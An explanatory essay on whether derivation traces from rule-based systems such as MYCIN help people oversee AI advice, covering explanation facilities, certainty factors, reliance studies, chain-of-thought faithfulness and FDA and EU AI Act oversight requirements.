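# Do derivation traces from symbolic reasoning systems help people oversee AI decisions?

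## What a derivation trace is and what an overseer needs from it

A derivation trace is the record of the rules and facts that a symbolic reasoning system used, step by step, to reach a conclusion. Symbolic systems are computer programs that combine explicit statements, such as "the patient takes warfarin", by fixed procedures. The classic kind is the rule-based system, or expert system, which applies if-then rules that come from human experts. Since people can read the rules, the program can explain its advice by printing the ones it used. Designers have offered such printouts since the 1970s, hoping that a doctor or an official could check the advice before acting on it.

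Whether a trace helps an overseer depends on the reader as much as on the program. A trace can be a perfect record of what the program did and still leave its reader no better at telling good advice from bad. It can also make the reader feel much better informed without improving their judgment.

### Rules, facts and working backward from a goal

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, draws on their work on MYCIN, an early program that advised physicians on infections. It describes a rule-based system as having three parts: a set of rules, a database of facts, and an interpreter that decides which rule to try next. The database holds general knowledge of the field, whatever the user has entered about the case, and everything the program has deduced so far.

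Each rule has an if-part, the premise, and a then-part, the conclusion. The premise lists conditions. When the data base satisfies all of them, the rule "fires" and its conclusion goes into the data base as a new fact, which other rules can then use. (Logicians use "premise" more broadly, for any statement an argument starts from, so that in their sense a rule is itself a premise.)

An interpreter can start from the facts and fire whatever rules they satisfy, but many advisory programs use backward chaining, which works from a goal to the facts that would establish it. The interpreter looks for rules whose conclusions would answer its question, then turns the premises of those rules into smaller questions. It repeats this until it reaches facts in the data base or has to ask the user. Along the way it can log every goal, every rule it tried, and the outcome. Scott and colleagues observe that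 where the rules are clear enough in themselves, an explanation "can simply entail printing each rule or its free-text translation".

### A faithful trace with a wrong conclusion

For example, an invented pharmacy program has two facts about a case. The first is that the patient takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. The second is that ibuprofen, the painkiller the patient has asked for, is available without a prescription. The program also has three rules.

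- Rule 1: If a patient takes warfarin, then the patient is on a blood thinner.
- Rule 2: If a medicine is available without a prescription, then it does not raise the risk of bleeding.
- Rule 3: If a patient is on a blood thinner and a medicine does not raise the risk of bleeding, then bleeding is no reason to withhold the medicine.

The goal is to establish that bleeding is no reason to withhold ibuprofen. The interpreter chains backward from this goal to Rule 3, which would establish it, and makes Rule 3's two premises its new goals. Rule 1 establishes the first premise because warfarin is in the database, and Rule 2 establishes the second because the database lists ibuprofen as available without a prescription. Rule 3 then fires, and the program clears the ibuprofen. The first four columns below are the program's trace, and a critic added the last two.

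| Step | Starting from | Rule | Conclusion | Does it follow? | Is the rule true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The patient takes warfarin | 1 | The patient is on a blood thinner | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Ibuprofen is available without a prescription | 2 | Ibuprofen does not raise the risk of bleeding | Yes | No |
| 3 | Conclusions of steps 1 and 2 | 3 | Bleeding is no reason to withhold ibuprofen | Yes | Yes |

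The advice is dangerous. Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding, and pharmacists learn to watch for its combination with warfarin. Yet the program made no reasoning error, and its trace is completely faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the output. In logical terms, the derivation is valid because the conclusion follows from the premises, but it is not sound because one of those premises is false.

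A reader who checks only whether each line follows from the lines above will therefore approve the advice. Catching the error takes knowledge that the trace does not supply, in this case a little pharmacology. A reader who has that knowledge can use the trace to find the error in Rule 2, which the advice alone would not reveal, and whoever maintains the program then knows which rule to repair.

Other faults are harder to see in a trace. Suppose the patient also has kidney disease, which is a separate reason to avoid ibuprofen, and the program has no rule about kidneys. The trace would not show the gap, because it lists only the rules that fired. Scott and colleagues wanted an explanation facility to answer a much wider set of questions than "how did you decide this?", including why the program did not use a piece of information and why it did not reach some other decision. A trace that records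 only successful steps does not answer either of those questions.

The trace also doesn't justify the rules. A justification, which explains why a rule is true of the world, would have served the pharmacy's customers better here, because anyone who tried to write one for Rule 2 would have found that the rule had no justification. A strategy explanation is different from both and covers why the program took up its questions in the order it did.

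### Language models, chains of thought and solvers

Most of the AI systems that people now consult are language models, which are programs that have learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text and produce new text piece by piece. A language model has no stored set of rules to print, but it can write out intermediate reasoning before or with its answer. This text is called chain of thought.

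A chain of thought can look much like the pharmacy's trace, but it is produced differently. The rule-based program logs its operations as it performs them. A language model generates its chain of thought by the same process as its answer, and nothing guarantees that the text describes what led to the answer. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) therefore do not treat such text as a faithful record of the model's internal computation. They ask whether it helps people check the output, which it might do even if it is unfaithful.

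Some systems combine the two approaches by attaching a language model to a solver, a program that derives conclusions from formal premises by fixed logical rules. The language model translates ordinary text into formal statements, a step researchers call autoformalization, and the solver reasons from those statements. The solver produces a derivation trace as strict as the one above, but the trace can have the same problem, because a bad translation can give the solver a premise like Rule 2.

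### Four things a trace might improve

"The explanation helped" can mean at least four things, and each has its own measure.

Felt understanding is a person's own rating of how well they understand. Researchers measure it with a questionnaire, for instance by asking people to rate how clear the program's reasoning was to them on a seven-point scale. These ratings are easy to collect, but they are weak evidence of anything beyond felt understanding, because people routinely overrate their grasp of how things work. Psychologists call this tendency the illusion of explanatory depth.

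A researcher has to test readers to measure how well they understand a trace, and a good test is to ask them for a prediction. For example, the researcher could ask what the pharmacy program would advise about aspirin, which is also available without a prescription. A reader who has followed the trace will answer that the program would clear aspirin too. Researchers can also ask about the trace's structure, such as which step matters most to the argument or which earlier steps a given step depends on.

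Error detection means noticing that a conclusion or a step is wrong and saying where. Researchers usually measure it by planting errors in some of the material and counting how many of them people find. They also need to measure how often the same people report errors in material that has none, because someone who objects to every trace would find every planted error but be useless as an overseer.

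Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish it from trust, which is an attitude, and from plain reliance, which is taking advice regardless of its quality. People can fall short by accepting wrong advice (overreliance) or rejecting correct advice (underreliance). To measure either, a researcher must know whether the advice was correct in each case.

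In the pharmacy case, a reader can do well on one of these four and badly on another. The reader who correctly predicted the advice on aspirin has shown comprehension but may still believe Rule 2, which is false. An experienced pharmacist might reject the ibuprofen advice without opening the trace, and so detect the error without understanding the program. A trainee might notice that Rule 2 is false and still follow the advice because they think the program is usually right. Detecting an error can even lead to a bad decision. The program would also use Rule 2 to clear loratadine, a hay-fever tablet that does not raise the risk of bleeding. A reader who rejects that advice because Rule 2 is false has found a real error but made the wrong decision.

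Experiments find similar gaps. Lim and colleagues showed 50 participants model-written reasoning in six formats, from a bare answer to elaborate plans and lists of subproblems, and measured structural understanding, error detection and trust separately. For the comparison, they kept only the 27 of 140 candidate problems on which all six formats reached the correct answer. They also planted a single error in each of 42 further traces. Participants preferred the formats with explicit plans or subproblems, but they found and located errors better in the plain step-by-step text. With the preferred formats, they also raised more false alarms on correct traces and showed high trust and little willingness to verify. The ranking of formats may not carry over to derivation traces, since participants read language-model text, but the study is relevant here because the formats people liked differed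 from those that helped them.

The planted errors in that design included "incorrect premises", which Lim and colleagues define as facts or assumptions that contradict the problem or an earlier step. An attentive reader can catch such an error from the trace alone. Rule 2 is false about the world but contradicts nothing in its trace, so the ability to spot contradictions, which this kind of experiment measures, would not have helped the pharmacy's patient. It is therefore worth asking what kind of error the researchers planted when reading any result on error detection.

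### Why a higher acceptance rate can mean nothing

A rise in acceptance does not by itself show that an explanation works, although acceptance is the easiest behavior to count. Suppose people receive advice on 100 yes-or-no decisions, and the advice is right in 80 cases and wrong in 20. Assume that rejecting wrong advice leads to the right decision and that rejecting right advice leads to a wrong one.

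| | Without the trace | With the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 72 | 78 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | 12 | 18 |
| Total accepted | 84 | 96 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 8 | 2 |
| Correct decisions | 72 + 8 = 80 | 78 + 2 = 80 |

With the trace, the reader accepts the advice in 96 cases instead of 84 but makes the same number of correct decisions. Of the 12 extra pieces of advice they accept, six are right and would otherwise have been rejected, and six are wrong and would otherwise have been caught.

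With the trace, underreliance falls from 8 in 80 (10%) to 2 in 80 (2.5%), but overreliance rises from 12 in 20 (60%) to 18 in 20 (90%). The reader accepts more advice, both right and wrong, and distinguishes less between the two. Without the trace, the reader was 30 percentage points more likely to accept right advice than wrong advice, but with it the difference is only 7.5 points.

Someone who accepted all 100 pieces of advice unread would also make 80 correct decisions. As the bottom row shows, the human check does no better than this in either column. Comparing the two columns only with each other would not reveal the problem.

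Readers with and without the trace tie at 80, but their mistakes may not do equal harm. If accepting wrong advice does three times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the total harm is 8 + (3 × 12) = 44 units without the trace and 2 + (3 × 18) = 56 with it. This is plausibly true in a pharmacy, where a needless phone call to the doctor does less harm than an internal bleed. Where rejecting right advice is the more harmful mistake, the same figures favor the trace. The figures also assume a yes-or-no decision. When there are many options, a person who rejects wrong advice may then pick a different wrong answer. Counting every such rejection as a correct decision therefore overstates readers' accuracy, and does so more without the trace, because those readers reject more wrong advice.

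Raees and Papangelis raise the same objection to much of the research on human decisions with AI. People who simply comply with a highly accurate system will perform well, and their agreement with it will look like good judgment. Their review narrowed 729 search results to 22 studies, partly by excluding work that measured only accuracy, agreement with the AI or switching to its answer. Twenty of the 22 studies took people through the decision in more than one step, which can record what a person thinks before seeing the advice and so distinguish people who were swayed by it from people who already agreed. The interventions these studies tried improved appropriate reliance in seven cases, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. The participants were novices in 20 of the studies, which limits how far the results apply to hospitals.

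### What US and EU rules ask of the human check

Regulators already rely on people being able to review a machine's reasons. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some clinical decision software out of the legal category of medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current interpretation of that exemption. It is non-binding guidance, issued on January 29, 2026 to replace a version dated January 6. Software must meet four criteria to qualify. It must not analyze medical images or certain signals, it must work from medical information, and it must support a health professional's decision by offering recommendations. The fourth criterion, which is the one relevant to traces, is that the software's purpose must include enabling the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations",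 so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The pharmacy program is close to the FDA's own examples, which include software that warns of drug interactions. A derivation trace also looks like a natural way to meet the fourth criterion. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of the method and its validation. It adds that it helps clinicians to see how the logic applied to the particular patient, such as how the patient's data matched the criteria in a practice guideline, which is close to what a trace shows. The agency also warns against information overload, and says that software for urgent, critical decisions cannot meet the criterion because a clinician is unlikely to have time for the review.

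The guidance devotes a paragraph to automation bias, the human tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, so the FDA evidently knows that clinicians who can review a recommendation may not actually do so. Even so, the criterion depends on what the software is intended to enable. The agency suggests only that developers may "in some cases" need usability testing to check whether they have met it, and it sets no threshold for how many wrong recommendations clinicians should catch. The rules are even less settled for newer systems. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, which includes language models.

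The European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while those systems are in use. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text as of July 27, 2026, the provider must deliver the system in a way that lets overseers understand its capacities and limitations, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and "remain aware" of automation bias. These requirements correspond fairly well to comprehension, error detection and appropriate reliance. Felt understanding is the easiest outcome to produce, but it would not satisfy any of them.

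*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, points out that a duty to make people aware of a bias is hard to enforce. It also criticizes the Act for focusing on providers, when a system's design and the setting in which people use it both contribute to the bias.

The duties do not apply yet either. They were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force six days earlier, postponed them. Stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and law enforcement, now have until December 2, 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, has until August 2, 2028. According to the October 2026 version of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), one reason for the delay is that the technical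 standards for high-risk systems were not ready. By that month the European standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, so providers have no harmonised standard for showing that human oversight of their system works.

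## How MYCIN explained its advice

MYCIN was a rule-based program, developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, that advised physicians on which antibiotics to give for bacterial infections. Its explanation commands are still the standard example of a derivation trace.

MYCIN was meant for physicians who had to decide on treatment early and with little information. For example, a cardiologist who is not an expert in infections may have to treat a heart patient who develops one after surgery. The laboratory may see bacteria growing in a specimen within 12 hours, but it needs 24 to 48 hours or more to identify them, so the physician often has to choose a drug before knowing the organism. *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program* (Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1975) includes a sample consultation about a 55-year-old man with bacteria in his blood.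 After 45 questions, MYCIN listed six possible organisms, and after three more, it recommended two drugs that together would cover all six.

Davis and colleagues wanted the program to support the physician's reasoning without replacing it, and did not want a "black box". They write that the need for coherent explanations was perhaps the main reason they chose symbolic rules over a purely statistical method.

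### From a debugging command to WHY and HOW

The explanation facility began as an aid to programmers. A rule prompted each question MYCIN asked, so Edward Shortliffe added a command called RULE that displayed the current rule in LISP, the system's programming language. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the MYCIN group's own history of this work, members agreed at their weekly meetings that an English version would partly justify the question to a physician, so they wrote a translator. When the first journal article on MYCIN appeared in 1973, the program's only form of explanation was a translated rule.

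Around the same time, Gorry, a researcher at MIT, published an essay on his group's program for diagnosing kidney failure. The program made good decisions, but Gorry argued that experts would also need to see the steps and facts behind a deduction, in medical terms, so that they could correct them. MYCIN's RULE command did not meet this need because it showed only one rule, with no way to reach the others. Over the next two years, Randall Davis replaced it with WHY, which could trace the reasoning up to the program's top goal, and added HOW, which traced it down. Carli Scott expanded a separate question-answering component that physicians could use after receiving the advice.

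In *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977) hoped that explanations would make the program more credible, teach its non-expert users, and help experts find rules that needed repair. The first aim can conflict with the last, since a reader who finds the program credible has less reason to look for a faulty rule.

### How a rule becomes an English sentence

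Each MYCIN rule is LISP code built from a library of 60 small standard components called primitives. Rule 009, for example, uses one primitive to test whether a property has a certain value, another to join the tests with "and", and a third to record the conclusion. In English, the rule is that if the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain) and a coccus (round), there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is *Neisseria*.

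Every primitive has a template with blanks. The template for a simple test amounts to "the [property] of [the object] is [value]", and the program fills the blanks with "gram stain", "the organism" and "gramneg". It translates the whole rule this way, so nobody has to write an English description of each new rule. The program translates the same code that it runs, so the explanation still matches the program's behavior after an expert changes a rule.

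Other parts of the program use the same templates to search the rules. To find every rule that can identify *Neisseria*, the program takes the stored list of rules that draw conclusions about identity and picks out those with *Neisseria* in the value slot.

### The history tree

During a consultation MYCIN builds a record that Scott and colleagues call the history tree. Each node is a goal, such as finding the organism's identity, with a note of how the program pursued it, whether by asking the user or by trying rules. For each rule the tree records whether it succeeded and, if not, why it failed. Each smaller question that backward chaining raises becomes a new goal further down the tree. One branch, slightly simplified, looks like this:

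- Goal: the identity of the organism
  - Rule 003, which uses the organism's category
    - Goal: the category of the organism
      - Rule 037, which uses the place where the patient caught the infection
        - Goal: whether the infection is hospital-acquired (question 15)

The published drawing of this tree also shows Rule 009 failing on its first clause. But the organism in the example is gram-negative and rod-shaped, so it satisfies the first clause and fails the second. This appears to be a mistake, which a reader can find only by comparing the drawing with both the rule and the facts.

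### Going up with WHY and down with HOW

MYCIN's question 15 is whether the patient's infection is hospital-acquired. The physician types WHY instead of answering. MYCIN restates this as a question about why this is important to determine, and its reply is that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It then prints Rule 037 with the premise in two parts.

The first part lists what MYCIN has already established: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). The second part is the condition still in question, that the patient did not acquire the infection in hospital. If that is also true, Rule 037 concludes that there is strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*, and weakly suggestive evidence (.1) that it is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

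If the physician types WHY again, MYCIN explains the next goal up the tree. It replies that it is using the category to determine the organism's identity, and it prints Rule 003. That rule compares the organism with the known members of its category. If any of them match it on certain properties, there is strongly suggestive evidence (.9) that each match is the organism's identity.

The HOW command moves down the tree. Each line of the display has a number, so the physician can type HOW 1.3 to ask how MYCIN established that the organism is facultative. The answer cites Rule 027, which gave .8 for facultative and .2 for anaerobic (growing without oxygen). If the physician types HOW 1.1 to ask about the gram stain, MYCIN answers "You said so" and refers to question 11.

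At that point the chain has reached the physician's own entry. If they typed the wrong stain result, they can discover the mistake here and use another command to change the answer. HOW 1.3 shows that the figure for "facultative" was only .8 and that the program also had some evidence for a rival. The first display listed "facultative" among the established facts with no figure, so a physician who did not type HOW would not learn either of these things.

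### Questions after the consultation

The question answerer accepted questions in ordinary English. Its methods were deliberately crude, because keywords were enough for the narrow vocabulary of infectious disease. It looked up each word in a dictionary of about 1,400 entries and compared the result with about 50 patterns to identify the type of question. A routine for that type then filled in an answer from the history tree or the rules.

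Because the tree records failures as well as successes, the program can explain why it did not reach a conclusion. In one example, the user asks why MYCIN ruled out streptococcus. MYCIN answers that only Rule 033 could have identified it, and that the rule required a round organism, a condition already known to be false. When the user asks why the organism is not round, MYCIN replies that it is definitely a rod, which excludes every other shape. The invented pharmacy program's trace could not have answered such questions. However, MYCIN would do no better with the missing rule about kidneys, because it has no record of a rule that nobody wrote.

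Getting a full answer could also take persistence. One user asks whether MYCIN found out about a blood count. The program never needed to, but the user learns why only after asking about two particular rules, whether the organism was a contaminant, and whether it was a certain species. Scott and colleagues present this as a strength because users can get as much detail as they want. However, users have to know what to ask next. Physicians who already suspect a mistake can trace it well this way, but they have no reason to start asking if they don't suspect one.

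### What the .8 means

The figures in the rules are certainty factors. A certainty factor runs from −1, when the evidence has effectively disproved a statement, to +1, when the statement is known to be true. The expert who supplies a rule also supplies its figure. If two rules support the same conclusion with positive figures *x* and *y*, MYCIN combines them with the formula

*x* + *y*(1 − *x*).

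If one rule supports a conclusion with a strength of .4 and another with .2, MYCIN combines them as .4 + (.2 × .6) = .52. The first rule leaves the conclusion .6 short of certainty, and the second closes a fifth of that gap. The order of the rules doesn't affect the total, which can never exceed 1.

A rule contributes its full figure only when its premise is certain. Shortliffe explains in *Details of the Consultation System* that MYCIN multiplies the rule's figure by the figure for the least certain clause of its premise. His example rule, which is much like Rule 037, has a figure of .8. The three clauses of its premise have certainties of 1, .8 and .6, so the conclusion gets .6 × .8 = .48.

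The same calculation applies to the hospital-acquired infection. HOW 1.3 gave .8 for the clause about oxygen. MYCIN treats a physician's answer as certain unless the physician gives a lower figure. If the other clauses are certain, Rule 037 supports Enterobacteriaceae at .8 × .8 = .64, but the WHY display shows .8.

| | In the WHY display | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | .8 | .64 |
| Phrase on MYCIN's scale | Strongly suggestive evidence | Suggestive evidence |

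The phrase changes because MYCIN uses "strongly suggestive" for figures of .8 and above and "suggestive" for figures from .4 up to .8. Both the number and the words in the display describe the rule, and here they overstate the support in this case. The gap can be much larger, because MYCIN treats a clause as satisfied once its figure exceeds .2. With a clause at .3, Rule 037 would still fire but contribute only .24, while its printed figure would remain .8.

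The question answerer shows more of the arithmetic. When a user asks how MYCIN knows that an organism is *E. coli*, it reports that the user had suggested this with a certainty of .3 and that three rules then raised the total to .47, .55 and .74. Because these are running totals, a reader has to work backward to find the last rule's contribution, which is (.74 − .55) / (1 − .55), or about .42. The WHY display prints .9 for that rule, Rule 003.

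Such discrepancies probably had little effect on treatment. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* notes that MYCIN's chains of inference were short and many premises were certain, so the multiplication often changed nothing. In 1979 William Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much the exact figures mattered by rerunning ten meningitis cases with every rule's figure rounded to a coarser scale. Rounding to the nearest .2 changed the list of suspected organisms in three cases and the recommended drugs in none. Rounding to 0, .5 or 1 changed the list in nine cases but the drugs in only three, probably because a single drug covers many organisms. A physician who mistook .64 for .8 would therefore seldom have prescribed differently, but would have misjudged the strength of the evidence.

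It is also hard to say what a certainty factor measures. Some came from published statistics on disease. Most combined the likelihood of a conclusion with the harm of missing it, and a low figure could also mean that the expert had doubts about the rule. For example, the rule for burned patients gives extra weight to *Pseudomonas* because that organism is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. A reader who sees only the number cannot tell how much each consideration contributed. This is Cohen and Grinberg's main objection to numerical certainties, which "hide the reasoning that produces them". Shortliffe himself came to favor belief networks, which rest on probability theory. *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, which he wrote with Heckerman, argues that they overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors.

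### What the trace guarantees

MYCIN's trace accurately reports the rules and facts the program used, because the English comes from the code that runs. It also helps that the trace prints each rule's text, because rules changed over the years but kept their numbers. The version of Rule 037 in Shortliffe's chapter requires an aerobic organism and has no clause about hospitals. A note in a patient's file that cited only "Rule 037" would not have identified the reason for the advice.

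The guarantee does not cover every question a physician might have. WHY always means "what will you use this answer for?" A physician who types it at question 15 may want to know something else, such as why bacteria caught in hospital tend to differ from those caught at home. MYCIN restates the question in its own terms, so the physician can at least see the misunderstanding, but cannot use the command to correct it. Clancey later used MYCIN's rules on steroids and tetracycline to show how much medical reasoning such answers leave out.

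Users can't question MYCIN's rule interpreter, which also combines the rules' results, the way they can question the rules. Scott and colleagues did not try to make the explanation facility examine the interpreter's code. Instead, programmers wrote their own knowledge of the interpreter into the routines that answer each type of question. Some of these answers are very good. In one, MYCIN explains that it skipped Rule 112 because using it would have led to circular reasoning, and offers to show the circle step by step. But MYCIN can give such an answer only if a programmer anticipated the question, and someone must update the routine whenever the interpreter changes to keep the answer correct.

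Davis and colleagues made a few of the interpreter's choices visible by writing them as "meta-rules", which are rules about which other rules to try. For example, the decision to ask about positive cultures before negative ones had been implicit in the order of a list in the code, but once it was written as a meta-rule, it could be printed like any other rule.

Because of an early flaw in MYCIN's arithmetic, a physician could check a trace one rule at a time, find every rule medically correct and every entry accurate, and still miss a wrong conclusion. The program originally added up the evidence for and against a conclusion separately and subtracted one total from the other. Eight or nine favorable rules could bring the support to .999, and a single opposing rule with a figure of .8 would then cut it to .199, just under the .2 threshold below which MYCIN treated a conclusion as unknown.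 *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reports that this occasionally led to wrong inferences. In about 1977 the group adopted a new formula, which divides the difference by 1 minus the smaller of the two totals. The same evidence then gives .199 / .2, or about .99.

### What the evaluations measured

The best-known test of MYCIN was a blinded evaluation of its prescriptions for ten cases of meningitis, published by Victor Yu and colleagues in 1979. Eight specialists judged the treatments chosen by MYCIN and by nine human prescribers without knowing which were MYCIN's. They found MYCIN's choices acceptable in 65% of their judgments, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five infectious-disease specialists on the faculty. The blinding was especially important because Yu had developed the meningitis rules.

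This is good evidence that MYCIN's advice was competent, but the specialists rated its treatments, not its explanations. They rejected MYCIN's choice in about a third of their judgments. Researchers could have used those rejections to study error detection by giving other physicians the same advice, with and without access to WHY and HOW, and counting how often each group objected to the rejected choices. This test would have been imperfect, because the specialists also rejected many of their colleagues' choices, and whether a treatment is acceptable is partly a matter of opinion.

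*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* describes no experiment that tested whether MYCIN's explanations helped the people who read them. It mentions a survey of physicians' attitudes and a psychological study of how physicians explain their reasoning to one another, but neither tested this. The program's developers did find the explanations valuable for debugging. They knew the rules well, though, so their experience is weak evidence about physicians who did not. There is no evidence from hospital practice either, because MYCIN never entered routine clinical use.

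The group came closest to evaluating the explanations in a series of seminars in 1979 and 1980, where members tried to work out why some answers had failed users. Some failed because MYCIN didn't keep track of the conversation, so each question had to make sense on its own. Others failed because a simple question could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user already knew. Many more failed because MYCIN lacked medical background knowledge. Its rules specified what to conclude from a premise, but it had no record of why the conclusion followed.

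## Why MYCIN's rules could not teach, and how NEOMYCIN was rebuilt

The MYCIN group learned a lot about what its explanations lacked when one member, William Clancey, tried to teach with them. Clancey joined the project in 1975 and wrote a tutoring program, GUIDON, for his thesis. It was running by early 1979. GUIDON took medical students through cases that MYCIN could solve, asked them what might be causing the infection, and compared their answers with what MYCIN's rules supported.

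In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey reports his surprise at "how little the explanation facility could accomplish for a student". Experts had supplied MYCIN's rules and the program could already print them in English, so it seemed that students could learn what the experts knew by working through them. Clancey's analysis, first published in 1983, traces the failure to knowledge that the experts had used to write the rules but had not included in them.

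### A tutor that rejected a reasonable answer

GUIDON's teaching methods were probably not the main problem. Clancey kept them separate from the medical knowledge, in about 200 tutoring rules that chose what to do at each point in a dialogue. In *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, Clancey (1986) recalls that it took about an hour to make GUIDON teach structural engineering from another program's rules.

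One exchange changed his view of MYCIN's rules. A student working on the case of a 34-year-old suggested that the cause might be *Neisseria meningitidis*, a bacterium that causes meningitis. When GUIDON prompted for supporting facts, the student gave the patient's age. The program responded that being 34 was not evidence for *Neisseria*. Yet one of MYCIN's rules lists *Neisseria* among the organisms to suspect in patients between 15 and 55.

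MYCIN had not applied that rule because it had not yet established the rule's other conditions. It had therefore reached no conclusion about *Neisseria*, and GUIDON treated the lack of a conclusion as a lack of evidence. GUIDON would have rejected any other reason the student gave in the same way. Clancey thought the student's answer was reasonable. The student had probably suspected meningitis from a few tentative findings and then thought of *Neisseria* because of the patient's age. MYCIN would consider *Neisseria* only after determining whether there was an infection, whether it was meningitis, and whether it was bacterial.

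Clancey could not solve this by having GUIDON accept every condition in a rule as evidence. Another rule says that if a patient is over 17 and an alcoholic, the cause may be *Diplococcus*, an older name for the pneumococcus. Nobody would suspect *Diplococcus* just because a patient is 34. The age condition only stops MYCIN from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. MYCIN stored both age conditions in the same form, so GUIDON could not tell which one was evidence.

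GUIDON's reply accurately described MYCIN's reasoning, which had concluded nothing from the patient's age, but it was medically wrong and would have misled a student who believed it.

### What the rules left out

The rule that first puzzled Clancey was that MYCIN should not prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic, to a child under eight. (Two of his later papers give the limit as seven, and a reader who has only the rule cannot judge which limit is better.) In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls writing an essay in April 1975 on why this rule was so hard to understand. He knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct.

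The reason is that tetracycline binds to growing bones and teeth and discolors the permanent teeth. MYCIN has no record of this. A physician who knows it also knows to break the rule when a child could die from an infection that no other available drug will treat, because stained teeth are a lesser harm than death. Someone who knows only the rule might think the drug could kill the child.

Rule 543, about steroids, has a different gap. It applies if the infection is meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, the meningitis is bacterial, and the patient is taking corticosteroids, which weaken the immune system. It concludes there is evidence for *E. coli* (.4), *Klebsiella* (.2) and *Pseudomonas*. A physician who types WHY sees the first three conditions listed as established facts.

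Those conditions are deliberately ordered to take MYCIN from a general disease to a more specific one, as a physician might. MYCIN's interpreter pursues them one after another, so a different order would produce a different consultation, even though the order of conditions joined by "and" makes no difference in logic. MYCIN cannot explain the order because nobody recorded the reason for it, and its rules also leave out the basic fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

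The conditions of a single rule can serve many different purposes, as in the rule about alcoholism that Clancey and Letsinger analyze clause by clause in *NEOMYCIN*.

| Condition | What it does |
|---|---|
| The infection is meningitis | Narrows the search to one disease |
| Only circumstantial evidence is available | Selects this rule over a companion rule for cases with laboratory evidence |
| The meningitis is bacterial | Narrows the search further |
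| The patient is over 17 | Stops MYCIN from asking whether a child is an alcoholic |
| The patient is an alcoholic | Gives the medical evidence for *Diplococcus* |

Only the last condition is a reason to suspect *Diplococcus*. According to Clancey, the vast majority of MYCIN's rules have just one such condition, and the others serve to screen or to set the context. MYCIN prints all the conditions in the same form, so a physician who wants to check the medical reasoning must first work out which condition contains it.

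The second condition in the table also reflects a general principle that circumstantial evidence should still count when there is laboratory evidence, but count for less. The experts applied this principle in 40 pairs of rules but never stated it. A reader who disagreed with it would have had to notice the pattern across the pairs, which a trace of one case would rarely show.

Some of MYCIN's behavior has no medical reason. When several rules apply to the same goal, MYCIN tries them in numerical order, which is the order someone typed them in. In one consultation, MYCIN asks, in order, whether the patient drinks heavily, caught the infection in hospital, has signs of an inflamed epiglottis, has an ear infection, and has had their spleen removed. The questions about alcohol and the spleen both test for *Diplococcus*, but three questions about other organisms come between them. A physician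 might look for clinical reasoning behind this sequence. The trace does not show that such reasoning determined the order of conditions within each rule but not the order of the rules.

### Strategy, structure and support

Around 1980, Clancey studied all of MYCIN's roughly 400 rules to see how to reorganize them for teaching. He concluded that explaining a rule takes three kinds of knowledge besides the rule itself. Strategy is the procedure that determines when to use the rule. Structure is the set of categories that connects the procedure to particular rules, such as "common causes" or "conditions that weaken the patient's defenses". Support is the rule's justification.

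| | Steroids rule | Tetracycline rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Consider factors that add to the list of possible causes | Consider reasons not to give a drug before prescribing it |
| Structure | Taking steroids is one of the conditions that weaken a patient's defenses | Age is one of the patient factors that can rule out a drug |
| Rule | Steroids suggest *E. coli*, *Klebsiella* or *Pseudomonas* | No tetracycline for a child under eight |
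| Support | Steroids impair the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection | The drug binds to growing bones and discolors teeth |

MYCIN's trace can print only the third row. A strategy explanation would come from the first two. Clancey also used the scheme to sort the reasons physicians gave him for asking a patient a question, since these could belong to any of the four rows.

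Some rules need little justification. Common knowledge is enough to support the rule that a male patient is not pregnant, and a rule that identifies an organism by its laboratory properties needs little more. Rules that rest on a disease process are harder to justify, and physicians often could not do it themselves. Clancey found their attempts so slow and tentative that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously followed, and in ordinary cases they no longer used the reasons behind these rules.

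A causal justification also has no natural end. One can explain the tetracycline rule by the stained teeth, the staining by how the drug binds to bone, and the binding by chemistry. Clancey says people stop asking when an explanation reaches something familiar, such as the fact that black teeth are undesirable. So a reader's satisfaction depends on what they already know, and is a poor sign that the explanation is correct. His example is the old teaching that "bacteria eat glucose". Biologists have discredited it, but it still helps students remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis, and a student who has learned it may feel that they understand the rule.

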